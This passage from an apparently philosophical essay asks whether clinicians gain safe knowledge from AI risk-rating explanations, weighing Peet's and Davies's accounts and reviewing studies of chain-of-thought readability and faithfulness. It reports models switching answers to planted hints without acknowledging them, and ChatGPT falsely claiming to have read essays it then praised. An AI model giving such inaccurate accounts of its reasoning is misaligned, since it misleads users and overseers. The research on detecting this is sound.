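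In this case, she correctly takes the sentence to mean that the heart tests drove the rating. Her belief passes Sosa's test unless the model could easily have written that sentence when age drove the rating, in which case her belief is unsafe however well she understood the sentence. On the wider test, which suits her question better, her belief is also unsafe if she could easily have concluded that nothing except the tests mattered, and been wrong about age. So vague wording can make her belief unsafe even when the model's report is accurate and she understands it. Experiments are needed to find out how easily readers slip from one reading to another.

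### What makes a reading correct when the speaker is a model

A human speaker's intentions are usually thought to determine what context-dependent words mean. Matt's answer was about his own food if he meant it to be. It is much less clear that a language model intends to say anything.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meanings only if someone produces them with suitable intentions, and that language models lack such intentions. In one of their examples, Sita says that Malik, who is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, "is quite tall". She is right if she is comparing him with other boys his age but wrong if she means people in general, so what she said depends on which comparison she intended. If a model produced the same sentence with no prompt to supply a comparison, nothing would determine which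 comparison applied. By the same reasoning, nothing would determine which test results are "relevant" in the clinician's sentence.

On this view, people give a model's text a meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, and the best meaning to choose is the one most likely to give them knowledge. The clinician's reading would then be neither correct nor incorrect about what the sentence means, though her belief about the model could still be true or false.

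Part of their case is that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe a later stage of processing, at which models represent a word differently depending on the words around it, and cite evidence that models distinguish fine shades of meaning this way. This undermines the claim that a model can't tell the two kinds of bat apart, although telling them apart is not the same as intending to refer to one of them.

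Stone and Stojnić think words can have meaning without an intention to communicate it, even when people use them. Suppose Dr. X accidentally sends a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm", meant for the doctor's child. A nurse who goes ahead with a patient's four o'clock test can rightly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. The words have their conventional meaning whatever Dr. X had in mind, and Stone and Stojnić hold that a model's words do too. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) likewise argues that meaning may not require an intention to communicate, and draws on theories that tie a word's meaning to its history of use.

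One of Stone and Stojnić's examples comes close to a self-explanation. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked how it would know which were strongest, it replied that it would know by reading them. It then praised essays it had not retrieved. People can call the reply about reading false only if they take its words in their ordinary sense.

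Linguistic convention may still leave a reader unsure what "relevant" means. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language, not speakers' intentions, settle what pronouns refer to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence compares what Phil and Liz did. Even if a rule does settle the reference, a reader has to work out which connection the sentence makes, and she may not have enough evidence to do so.

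A sentence's conventional meaning may also be less than what anyone learns from it. According to Pollock (2023), in *Testimonial knowledge and content preservation*, "There is milk in the fridge" is strictly true if there is a dried trace of milk on the fridge ceiling, though someone who wants milk for her coffee will take it to mean more. On some accounts, the question a sentence answers supplies part of the missing meaning. Pollock discusses the reply "Steel is strong enough" to a question about which material could withstand the stresses on a space shuttle. The question shows what the steel must be strong enough for, but not how long it must last or how thick it may be. Similarly, a question about heart risk helps the clinician by making the heart tests the natural topic, but it doesn't settle whether the kidney tests count or whether age contributed.

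A third possibility is that a word's meaning depends on the part it plays in the model's processing. Some philosophers think people's words get their meaning in a similar way, from the role the associated concepts play in a person's reasoning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject this view for models. They argue that a model may use "and" in keeping with the rules of logic, but an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern without meaning "and".

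Under this idea, "the relevant test results" in the clinician's sentence might refer to whichever results the model weighed. The sentence then couldn't be wrong about which tests mattered, and the clinician could understand it perfectly without learning which tests they were. It could still be false, because age might have driven the rating instead. The model wrote the explanation after giving the rating, so the explanation can't have helped produce it. Any role that fixed the explanation's meaning would have to be in the processing that produced its words.

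We don't need to settle this dispute to decide whether the clinician's belief is safe. Peet says his problem can arise on different accounts of meaning, even if what the speaker said is indeterminate, as long as speaker and hearer both think the speaker has asserted something. A model may not think it has asserted anything. But the clinician still forms a belief about how the model reached its rating, and that belief is true or false depending on how the model reached it.

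The most practical way to judge whether a user read an explanation correctly is to compare her reading with the explanation's conventional meaning, narrowed by the question it answers. Other people can make this comparison without knowing what happened inside the model. If it leaves several readings open, all of them belong on the list of candidates.

### Whether a model's explanation is testimony

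Peet's argument concerns testimony, and many philosophers would say that a model can't give any. Bell's *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) points out that most definitions require the speaker to intend to communicate something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own view leads them to conclude that a model's output isn't testimony, though they accept that people can gain knowledge from it. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) takes a middle position: a model trained on text inherits products of human testimony but not the standing of someone who testifies. On this view, the model doesn't take responsibility for what it writes, though a human speaker normally does.

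Some philosophers respond by revising the definition of testimony or coining a new term for what models produce. Bell prefers to keep the definition and treat models *as if* they were human testifiers when this helps answer a question, while keeping track of the differences. Using Matt and Sally to understand the clinician's case follows this approach. The comparison works well for the reader, who has words on a screen and limited evidence about what they cover. It works less well for the source, because Matt answers from something he knows, while a model's explanation may have little connection with what produced its rating.

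*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) sets out a reply that someone more optimistic about models might give. Even if a model can't assert anything, its sentences might pass on information as a person's assertions do, provided that an earlier information state reliably causes those sentences. For example, a computer's announcement over an airport loudspeaker may be as informative as an employee's. The proviso matters to the clinician because if the model's actual reasons reliably caused its explanations, she could learn about those reasons from what it wrote, whether or not philosophers called it testimony.

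### What an ideal speaker would do

Peet describes an ideal speaker who knows which readings her words leave open, and leaves open only those she knows to be true. Her hearers would usually form safe beliefs even if they couldn't tell which reading she meant. Molly does something similar for Marie at the party, because she would speak up if Sam's reading were false.

An ideal explanation of the patient's rating might be: "The normal heart tracing and blood test for heart damage lowered the rating most. The patient's age lowered it slightly. The liver tests and cholesterol result had no effect." If this is accurate, the clinician is unlikely to be wrong about which tests counted or whether age mattered. She still wouldn't know how an abnormal heart tracing would have changed the rating, so an ideal speaker might add that too.

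To write like this, a model would need accurate information about what produced its rating and about how clinicians are likely to read its words. Human speakers often don't know how their words will be read, but Peet thinks that they choose them more carefully when a misunderstanding could do harm, and that their hearers are slower to accept what they say. Misunderstandings in a hospital can do harm, so a doctor explaining a rating to a colleague would probably name the tests. A model that attaches the same stock sentence to every low rating doesn't adjust its wording in this way. Unless the clinician can ask which tests the sentence refers to and get a reliable answer, she has to guard against misreading it, for instance by believing only what all the candidate readings imply, which Davies calls the e-method.

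## Believing only what every reading supports

Davies, in *Testimonial Knowledge and Context-Sensitivity*, accepts that a hearer often can't tell exactly what a speaker said, but holds that she can still learn something by using the e-method, which is to believe only what would be true on every candidate reading.

Davies first objects that Peet's definition of safety mostly leaves out the hearer's method. On that definition, a close case in which Sally picks a reading of Matt's answer at random counts against her belief, even if she formed it with care. If we consider only cases in which she uses the same method, her thin evidence makes her belief unsafe only if she handles that evidence badly.

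Write E for the e-method and K for the set of candidate readings. The rule is:

*believe q by E only if every reading in K implies q.*

If the correct reading is in K and is true, then q is true as well, because the correct reading implies it. The hearer's belief is therefore safe if two things hold in every close case where she forms it by E:

- the correct reading is among her candidates;
- the speaker's words are true on that reading.

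A user who believes only what every reading supports never has to work out which reading is correct. To satisfy the second condition, Davies assumes that the speaker is trustworthy and that the hearer is suitably sensitive to this.

The hearer usually believes less than the speaker said. This need not prevent her from gaining knowledge, even on Peet's later view. In *Understanding, Luck, and Communicative Value*, Peet requires only that the hearer's belief match the speaker's claim in truth value, and that the match not be accidental.

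### Whether people already do this

Davies thinks hearers commonly use the e-method without noticing, and supports this with three scenes in which someone says "there isn't any food". In the first, you find a recording of the sentence and know nothing about who said it or where. In the second, a woman says it in a sorry tone to her begging dog. In the third, a homeless woman says it to another while they search a dumpster.

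Davies expects people to conclude almost nothing from the recording. They would conclude from the woman with the dog that there is nothing she thinks her dog would eat, but not that there is nothing for a baby to eat. They would conclude from the women at the dumpster that there is nothing the speaker would think fit to eat, but form no view about dog food. In each scene people believe about as much as their evidence supports, which Davies takes as initial evidence that they use the e-method.

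This is weak evidence about the clinician, because Davies is predicting how people would respond, not reporting an experiment. His listeners are also overhearing strangers, which gives them an obvious reason to be cautious. Sally and the clinician are getting an answer to their own question, and they probably feel that they have understood it.

Peet stresses that people interpret casual remarks quickly and with little thought. Davies replies that quick judgments can still follow the evidence closely, as they do in people trained to read radiographs or recognize birds. Understanding speech may be a similar skill. If so, the clinician acquired it mostly by listening to people, and it may work less well with a model.

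### Beliefs that people never put into words

In *Testimony and the Epistemic Uncertainty of Interpretation*, Peet rejects a proposal much like the e-method because he thinks hearers also form more specific beliefs. Someone who sees a racing car coming may cover her ears because she believes it will be loud, without consciously thinking "that car will be loud". Sally's surprise at finding Tom's food likewise shows that she had an unspoken belief, which doesn't follow from what Matt said if he was talking only about his own food.

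Peet continues the story to argue that Sally believed Tom had no food, and didn't just think it likely. Tom's partner comes in and asks whether anyone knows if there is any food, and Sally says there isn't. Her answer covers Tom's food, since his partner could eat it, and people don't usually assert something they merely think likely.

Sally may hold a cautious belief alongside the specific one, but Peet thinks this helps little. He imagines seeing a water bottle when his expectations would have made him see one even if it had been a beer bottle. He would still know that there is a bottle in front of him, but he would act on the belief that it is a water bottle. Similarly, a clinician who believes that age played no part is likely to act on that belief, even if she also holds a more cautious one.

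Davies answers that Sally's surprise doesn't show that she went beyond her evidence. Her question leads up to a request for something to eat. Matt apologizes and suggests pizza, which makes sense as a refusal of that request. If they were making an inventory of a shipwreck, the same reply would sound like a joke. So whatever exactly Matt said, it implies that there is no food Sally could eat. She also knows that Tom shares his food, so on every reading her evidence leaves open, there is no food of Tom's that she could eat. Davies concludes that Peet listed the candidates before he had finished describing what Sally knew.

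This answer seems to have a problem if Tom is keeping a birthday cake for the next day, because Matt's reply could then be true although Tom has food. Davies asks whether Sally would think Matt had said something false once she learned what the cake was for. She wouldn't, so her belief never covered a cake like that.

Davies expects other examples to fail in the same way. Any good reason to believe something based on a speaker's words is also a reason to think that his words imply it. But such reasons can mislead. If Matt was thinking only of his own food, the correct reading may not be among Sally's candidates, and her belief can be unsafe even though she used the e-method. Davies accepts this, but he sees no reason why having little evidence should make such mistakes common.

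The clinician may have a misleading reason of this kind. When a colleague tells her that a patient is at low risk because the test results were normal, she can expect him to mention age if it mattered much. She can't expect the same from a model's explanation unless the model's explanations usually mention every important factor.

### Misplaced certainty

Davies thinks the greater danger is confidence in the wrong reading. In one of his examples, John's parents are secretly preparing him for boarding school. His mother asks whether John is ready, meaning ready for the entrance exam, and his father says yes. John's sister, who is sitting between them, knows nothing about the school and concludes that he is ready for soccer practice, which he is upstairs getting dressed for. The e-method can't help her because she never considers the correct reading.

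The cause can also lie in the hearer. Lucy tells a colleague that she has sent the day's information to "everyone". He wrongly believes that she favours her friends, so he takes "everyone" to mean only them. Davies gives similar examples involving social anxiety and prejudice against women.

A clinician who had spent years using an older risk score based only on test results could make the same kind of mistake. She might assume the new model works the same way and never consider that it could use age. Noticing that "relevant" is vague wouldn't correct this, because her mistake is about which factors the model uses.

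Davies and Peet both think that hearers usually settle on one reading without noticing the others. They disagree about whether thin evidence makes harmful misreadings likely. Experiments with readers would need to test this for model explanations.

### What the readings have in common

The strongest claim that all the candidate readings imply is their disjunction, the statement that at least one of them is true. Any other claim they all imply follows from the disjunction and may be weaker. For example, if a friend's message could mean either that she arrived on Monday or that she arrived on Tuesday, the strongest conclusion is that she arrived on one of those two days. Both readings also imply that she has arrived, which is weaker because it would be true even if she had come on Friday. Peet treated what the readings share as equivalent to their disjunction, but Davies points out that it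 need not be.

Believing that one of several readings is true also differs from believing that the speaker meant one of them. In Suda's account, Sally believes that what Matt said is one of the listed readings. That belief could be true even if Matt was lying and the fridge was full. The e-method instead gives Sally a belief about the food. Likewise, the clinician could believe that the sentence has one of four meanings without believing anything about how the model reached its rating.

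A hearer can use background knowledge to work out what the readings imply. The detective's colleague in Peet's murder case can do this because he knows that both readings are about the same killer.

### The method applied to the clinician's sentence

The columns of the table below give the four candidate readings from the previous section, and each row gives something the clinician might believe.

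| Does the reading imply that... | The normal heart tests drove the rating | Every normal test in the record drove the rating | The tests the model weighed drove the rating, and nothing else did | The rating would have been higher had any heart test been abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least one normal test result counted towards the low rating? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| at least one normal heart test counted? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
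| the normal heart tests drove the rating? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| nothing except test results counted? | No | No | Yes | No |
| an abnormal heart test would have raised the rating? | No | No | No | Yes |

Only the belief in the first row follows from all four readings, so the e-method lets the clinician believe that **at least one normal test result counted towards the low rating**. This assumes that the record contains at least one heart test and that the tests in question were normal.

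The "yes" in the last column of the first row depends on a further assumption, that the reading means changing a heart test would have raised the rating with the rest of the record kept the same. Without that assumption, the reading could be true even if no test result directly affected the rating. For example, an abnormal heart tracing might have led the referring doctor to write a worried letter, and the model might have given a higher rating because of the letter while ignoring the tracing.

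The clinician has to give up the belief that the normal heart tests drove the rating. The belief is true, and she understood the sentence correctly, but it doesn't follow from the last two readings. If the model weighed only the kidney tests, the heart tests had no effect on the rating. If an abnormal heart test would have raised the rating, the normal ones made some difference, but age may have made a bigger one. So the e-method replaces her original belief with a weaker one, rather than showing that the original was safe.

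She can no longer infer that nothing else counted. For all she knows, the patient's age or a reassuring remark in the referral letter also lowered the rating. She also can't infer that an abnormal result would have changed the rating. This is a serious loss, because if a new test comes back abnormal and the rating stays low, she can't tell from the belief she has left whether something has gone wrong.

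More evidence can justify some of the beliefs she had to give up. If she knows that the model receives only heart tests, then the third reading, like the others, implies that at least one heart test counted, so she can justifiably believe that. Considering another possible reading can instead leave her with fewer justified beliefs. For example, the sentence might only mean that normal results are a good medical reason for a low rating, whatever the model actually used. If she can't rule this out, she can't justifiably believe even that a test result counted. But she is asking why the model gave this rating, which makes that reading less likely.

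In *Communicating in Contextual Ignorance*, Davies looks for a statement that is *part* of every candidate reading, which takes more than being implied by each one. "Kurakhove is in Ukraine" is part of "Kurakhove is a town in Ukraine". "Kurakhove is in Ukraine or it is snowing" is also implied by that sentence, but isn't part of it. In another example, a man preparing for a party says that every beer is in the bucket. He could mean the beers he and his flatmate bought, the beers they will serve or all the beers in the apartment. Davies thinks a hearer can still be confident that part of the man's claim is that the beers they bought are in the ice-filled bucket.

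The clinician's remaining belief, that at least one test result counted, seems to fail this stricter test. One of Davies's conditions is that whatever would make the part true must be contained in something that would make the whole true. A liver test that counted would make her belief true, but it is not part of what would make true the claim that the heart tests drove the rating. This failure matters if she wants to report part of what the model wrote, but a belief is safe as long as every reading implies it.

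### When the reader needs the exact scope

Suda accepts the e-method for ordinary testimony but argues that it fails for consent. An owner who says "I agree to lend you my car" informs the borrower and also makes it permissible for him to take the car. The permission covers only the uses the owner is willing to allow, so the borrower needs to know exactly which uses those are.

The owner herself may be unable to list the readings. She wants the car kept clean, but she doesn't realize that this rules out driving it after a garlicky meal until it comes back smelling of garlic. If the borrower never thought of garlic, he couldn't have listed that reading either. Mistakes about consent can also do great harm. In another of Suda's examples, a patient agrees to cancer treatment only if it preserves her fertility, and her doctor doesn't realize she has set this condition. By contrast, someone who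 just wants to know whether a friend bought a bracelet doesn't need to know what kind it was.

A missing reading matters only if the hearer's belief doesn't follow from it. The borrower can safely believe that the owner agreed to *some* use of her car, because that follows from the garlic reading too. But he can't tell from this whether he may drive home after dinner, so the e-method gives him a belief that is safe but too weak for his purpose. Suda suggests that he settle the one condition that bears on his plans. If he intends to drive a long way, he should find out whether the owner limited the mileage.

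Suda doesn't discuss model explanations, but some readers of those explanations have a similar need. An auditor checking that a model ignores age must know whether anything except the test results counted. A patient who suspects that the laboratory mixed up his cholesterol sample must know whether the cholesterol result counted. Neither can find this out from the e-method, but each could follow Suda's advice and ask about the one factor that matters. For a patient who only wants to know whether his tests played any part in the rating, the belief he gets from the e-method is enough.

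The auditor still has an advantage over the borrower, who has to learn from the owner what she permits. Whether the patient's age affected the rating doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the word "relevant", and the auditor can check it with a counterfactual test. A patient usually can't run this test, so he depends more on the wording of the explanation.

### When the explanation is false on every reading

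The e-method keeps the clinician from misreading a true explanation, but she can still believe a false one. Suppose the model based its rating on age alone and then wrote its usual sentence about normal test results. All four readings of that sentence would be false, but she would wrongly believe that at least one normal test result counted, because every reading implies it.

A weaker belief is sometimes true even when the explanation is false. If the model relied mostly on age, gave a normal kidney test a little weight and ignored the heart tests, all four readings would be false, but her remaining belief would be true. She would be right by luck, because she couldn't tell this case from the one in which only age counted.

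In the hospital with two models, suppose that model A, which rated this patient, reports its reasons accurately, while model B ignores test results but writes the same sentence. The scheduler could just as easily have sent the record to model B. In that close case, the clinician would read the sentence with the same caution, but she would be wrong to believe that at least one normal test result counted. So if her method is to read the explanations on the hospital's screen and believe only what every reading implies, even this modest belief is unsafe.

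## Checking whether people read such explanations correctly

Experiments can help settle whether Peet or Davies is right about how easily people misread model explanations. The most direct experiment would show people an explanation and find out what they take it to mean. Most researchers have instead tested whether readers can work out how the model behaves.

### Finding the sentence that mattered

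In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a chain of thought affected later ones. Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, correctly solved the same 15 school mathematics problems, and the researchers split the 30 chains of thought into sentences.

To check whether one sentence depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept everything else and had the model write the later sentence again. Write q for the problem, s₁, s₂ and so on for the sentences, and G for the sentence the model writes next. Then, for any sentence s_c that comes before s_t but not immediately before it:

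*s_t depends on s_c if and only if G(q, s₁, …, s_{t−1}) differs in meaning from G(q, s₁, …, s_{t−1} without s_c).*

The models always chose the most likely next word, so random variation couldn't explain a difference. Another language model scored how similar the old and new sentences were, and the researchers used only the clear cases.

Eighty native English speakers with university degrees each answered 50 questions. Each question showed a chain of thought up to a target sentence, with four of the earlier sentences marked. Only one of these four would have changed the target if deleted. Participants had to identify that sentence, and a hint showed them how the changed target would begin.

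In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly total, which is 540 metres. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The options are:

- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the length of each sprint
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

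The answer is C, though B looks right because only it contains the distance. Deleting B makes no real difference, presumably because the model can still get the distance from the problem. Without C, the model writes a sentence that begins "So first, maybe I should find".

Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. A scientific background, familiarity with chains of thought and time spent on a question made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts but 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing.

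Pooling the answers helped a little. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the participants agreed on an answer, and that answer was right 40% of the time. The abstract gives 42% for questions with high agreement, which is impossible with 25 questions because ten correct answers make 40% and eleven make 44%. Levy and colleagues also report 40% when they count questions on which only 30% of participants agreed.

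### What the 29% measures

The result shows that people can rarely tell which sentences in a chain of thought influenced which others just by reading it. It doesn't show that they misread 71% of explanations, because someone can understand every sentence about James's sprints and still choose B.

Deleting a single sentence is a narrow test of whether a later sentence depends on it. If a number appears twice in a chain of thought, deleting either mention leaves the other in place, so a later sentence may count as depending on neither. The test also excludes the sentence just before the target, because a model will write its last sentence again if it is deleted. In a question about a dance class, the target is "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4", and the sentence before it states that 25% is a quarter. Participants couldn't choose that sentence, even though its link to the target is the most obvious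 one in the passage.

A sentence can also change without the reasoning changing. In the dance question, deleting the correct option makes the model start calculating 25% of 16 as a decimal, which leads to the same number. In another question, the model works out that 16 glasses cost $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought this depended on the step that calculates the discounted price. The correct answer was the opening phrase, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model goes straight to stating the total. A reader who misses this dependence has still understood how the text gets from the prices to $64.

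The participants may have been following the argument. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that the argument need not match the computation behind the text. Following the argument is a sensible way to read a person's working, and few people have practised imagining how removing one sentence would affect a later one.

Levy and colleagues argue that readers who get these dependences wrong may draw wrong conclusions about how the model reached its answer. That is a real risk for someone who studies a raw chain of thought to find out, for example, what prompted the model to check its work. But the 29% is weak evidence about the clinician, who instead reads one sentence, written after the rating, and forms a belief about which parts of the patient's record mattered.

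Long chains of thought can also simply be hard to follow. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) concentrated on different steps, and several couldn't connect premises to conclusions where the text branched or corrected itself. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people gave DeepSeek-R1's raw text an average of 3.46 for "I understood the reasoning", compared with at least 4.27 for summaries and after-the-fact explanations. But people's sense that they understood is poor evidence that they did. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), readers gave the highest ratings for helping them understand how the AI reached its answer to explanations that the researchers had generated independently.

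### Predicting answers to altered questions

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave people a task closer to what the clinician might do with an explanation. Their 28 student volunteers saw a yes/no question and the answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. They then predicted how GPT-4 would answer an altered version of the question, first without its explanation and later with it. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become a question about a sports car. The study used 50 original questions, each with seven altered versions.

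| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced the key term | 76% | 80% |
| Reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Changed a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| GPT-4 wrote a new question | 46% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 wrote a new question | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 wrote a new question | 56% | 54% |
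| **Overall** | **61.4%** | **63.4%** |

Overall, the explanations led to about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, and Hong and Roth acknowledge that their study is too small to detect small effects reliably. The explanations raised people's confidence in their predictions far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The participants' notes suggest that they did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, and badly when it contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. As an example of an explanation that distracts, Hong and Roth give one that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. One participant took this comparison to settle how the model would answer about police officers.

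These results are compatible with the 29%, because a reader can pick out a stated criterion and apply it to a new question without knowing which sentences in a chain of thought influenced which others. Both effects are also small. Participants identified these influences slightly better than chance, and explanations improved their predictions by two percentage points.

Explanations seemed to help much more when language models stood in for the human readers. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But Hong and Roth counted a refusal to guess as an error, and much of the weaker model's gain came from guessing more often. In one condition, the share of questions it guessed on rose from 57% to 91%, while its accuracy when it guessed rose only from 84% to 88%. The models' predictions also matched people's only about 60% of the time.

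Language models can predict another model's answers while making little use of the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of a classification task and the names of the possible answers, but no explanations or examples. On several datasets, the models still predicted over 70% of the other model's answers, apparently by solving the task themselves. A person who predicts well may therefore be relying on knowledge of the subject rather than an understanding of the explanation, just as a clinician could often predict a risk rating from her medical training alone.

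Prediction tests also can't distinguish a participant who misread an explanation from an explanation that was inaccurate. If GPT-4 misstated its reasons, a participant who understood the explanation perfectly could still predict the wrong answer. The same problem affects Normalized Simulatability Gain, a score for how much explanations improve such predictions.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

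Researchers can isolate misreading by using explanations they know to be accurate. Xuan, Small and colleagues did this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, a study from before 2025, using simple models whose workings are fully visible. They showed 200 people in the UK four kinds of explanation for predictions about disease risk. For each kind, participants judged one statement that the explanation settled and one that it left open. They answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

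Between 50% and 85% of participants correctly judged what the explanation stated, depending on its kind. At most 39% recognized what couldn't be concluded from it. For example, a chart showed how important each factor was to the model overall. It didn't show whether a higher value would raise or lower the predicted risk, but many participants thought they could tell. Participants most often drew unsupported conclusions from the two kinds of explanation they understood best. For two of the four kinds, participants who made this mistake were significantly more confident than those who didn't.

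Readers may fill such gaps with their own views. Yang, Folke and Shafto, in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, also from before 2025, proposed that people assume an AI thinks as they do and compare its explanation with the one they would have given. Participants saw an image and predicted which category the AI would put it in, some of them with a map of the regions that mattered to the AI. Write x for the image, e for the map and c for a category. The theory is that people estimate how likely the AI is to choose c as follows:

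*P(c | e, x) ∝ P(c | x) × p(e | c, x)*

The first term on the right is what people expected before seeing the map. The second term increases the more closely the map resembles the one they would have drawn for that category. Without a map, people predicted the AI poorly when it was wrong, because they expected it to agree with them, and the maps helped most in those cases. The clinician may likewise expect the model to weigh a record as she would, so an explanation that resembles her own reasoning will do little to correct that expectation if the model works differently.

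In a more recent study, *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit. One chart showed how much each factor had raised or lowered an applicant's score. Four of the nine wrongly thought that it also showed what would happen if a factor changed. One reasoned that because three factors had counted against the applicant, their values must be low and should go up. But a factor can also count against someone by being too high. The clinician would make a similar mistake if she inferred from "the normal heart tests drove the rating" that an abnormal heart test would have raised it.

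Xuan and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 316 people. Those who saw only the chart of factors, with a short note on what it showed, correctly answered 67.6% of the questions that could be answered from it. On questions that couldn't, they chose "cannot tell from this explanation" only 28.7% of the time. The figure was 16.4% for people who saw curves of how the score would change as one factor varied.

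This evidence favours Peet. A reader who follows Davies's e-method should answer "cannot tell" whenever the explanation leaves a question open, but most people didn't, even when they were given that option. Davies could reply that understanding speech is a different skill from reading a chart, and one that people have practised far more. A direct question may also push readers towards an answer they wouldn't have reached on their own. The experiments covered charts, formulas and short statements from explanation software, not sentences a language model wrote about itself, so applying these percentages to the clinician would be a guess.

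Showing the interviewees all three explanations together rarely corrected their mistakes, because they held on to their first interpretation and looked for agreement. In the online experiment, some people first practised with a chatbot that told them when an explanation couldn't answer their question and offered one that could. Later, without the chatbot's help, they recognized 65.7% of the open questions about the chart of factors and 60.6% of those about the curves.

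A reader can also misunderstand which question an explanation answers. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". They note that even data scientists experienced in studying causes have trouble keeping such questions apart. The clinician could likewise confuse the patient's risk with the model's rating.

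### Measuring how people read one explanation

None of these experiments gives an error rate that an assessor could apply directly to the clinician's sentence. The assessor needs to know what share of readers reach each possible reading of that sentence, and how sure those readers are. The following procedure adapts the questions that Xuan and colleagues used for charts, and its other steps are inferences from the problems described above.

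1. **Write a statement for each candidate reading.** For the clinician's sentence, these would include "the normal heart tests drove the rating", "nothing except test results counted" and "an abnormal heart test would have raised the rating". Add "the patient really is at low risk because the tests are normal", to catch readers who confuse the patient with the model.
2. **Recruit readers like the real users.** Show clinicians the explanation as it appears on the hospital's screen, along with the patient's record. Show a second group the same record and rating without the explanation. If both groups accept a statement equally often, readers are probably relying on what they already believed.
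3. **Start with an open question.** Ask why the model gave this rating, before any of the statements can suggest an answer. Then ask whether it would surprise them to learn that age had also lowered the rating, since surprise can reveal an unspoken belief, as it did with Sally.
4. **Go through the statements.** For each one, readers answer "true", "false" or "cannot tell from this explanation" and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. They should judge every statement, because one person can accept several readings at once.
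5. **Report each share with its confidence and margin of error.** If 10 of 50 clinicians accept "nothing except test results counted", the share is 20%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. Even if none of the 50 accept it, the true figure could be as high as 6%.

The assessor should then repeat the procedure with explanations for other patients, because error rates in these experiments varied widely with the kind of explanation and question.

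The share of readers who interpret the sentence a certain way doesn't directly show how easily one particular clinician could have read it differently. The 10 who think that only test results counted may all have trained on an older risk score that used only those, and the clinician may never have seen that score. Testing the same people again a few weeks later, with similar patients and slightly different wording, would show whether each person's reading is stable.

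## Checking whether similar explanations are accurate

The clinician can read an explanation correctly and still be misled if it is inaccurate. To judge whether her belief is safe, an assessor also needs to know how often the same model writes similar sentences that are false.

Researchers can't look up a model's true reasons and compare them with its explanation, so they mostly use two kinds of test. In a hint test, they add something to the input that changes the model's answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it. In a prediction test, they check whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar inputs.

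### Planting a hint

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that option for the new question too, but never mentioned the pattern in their explanations. When the pattern pointed to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for that answer, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

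Two years later, Chen and colleagues put suggested answers into the prompt. When a suggestion changed the model's answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1, both of which are now old models.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then answered them again with hints pointing to a wrong option. One hint was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured that option, and another was a claim that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases across the five hints that consisted of added text. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash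 to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted it poorly.

These higher rates don't show that newer models explain themselves better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test and 39% in the earlier one. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the first test, and that the new judge used a broader definition of acknowledging a hint.

### How the scoring changes the result

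The measured acknowledgment rate can depend as much on the judge as on the model. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 chains of thought in three ways. A search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" gave a rate of 74.4%. The rate rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models also judged the texts without such a phrase. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer, the rate was the 69.7% reported above.

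| Hint | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor favours this option | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose this option before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |
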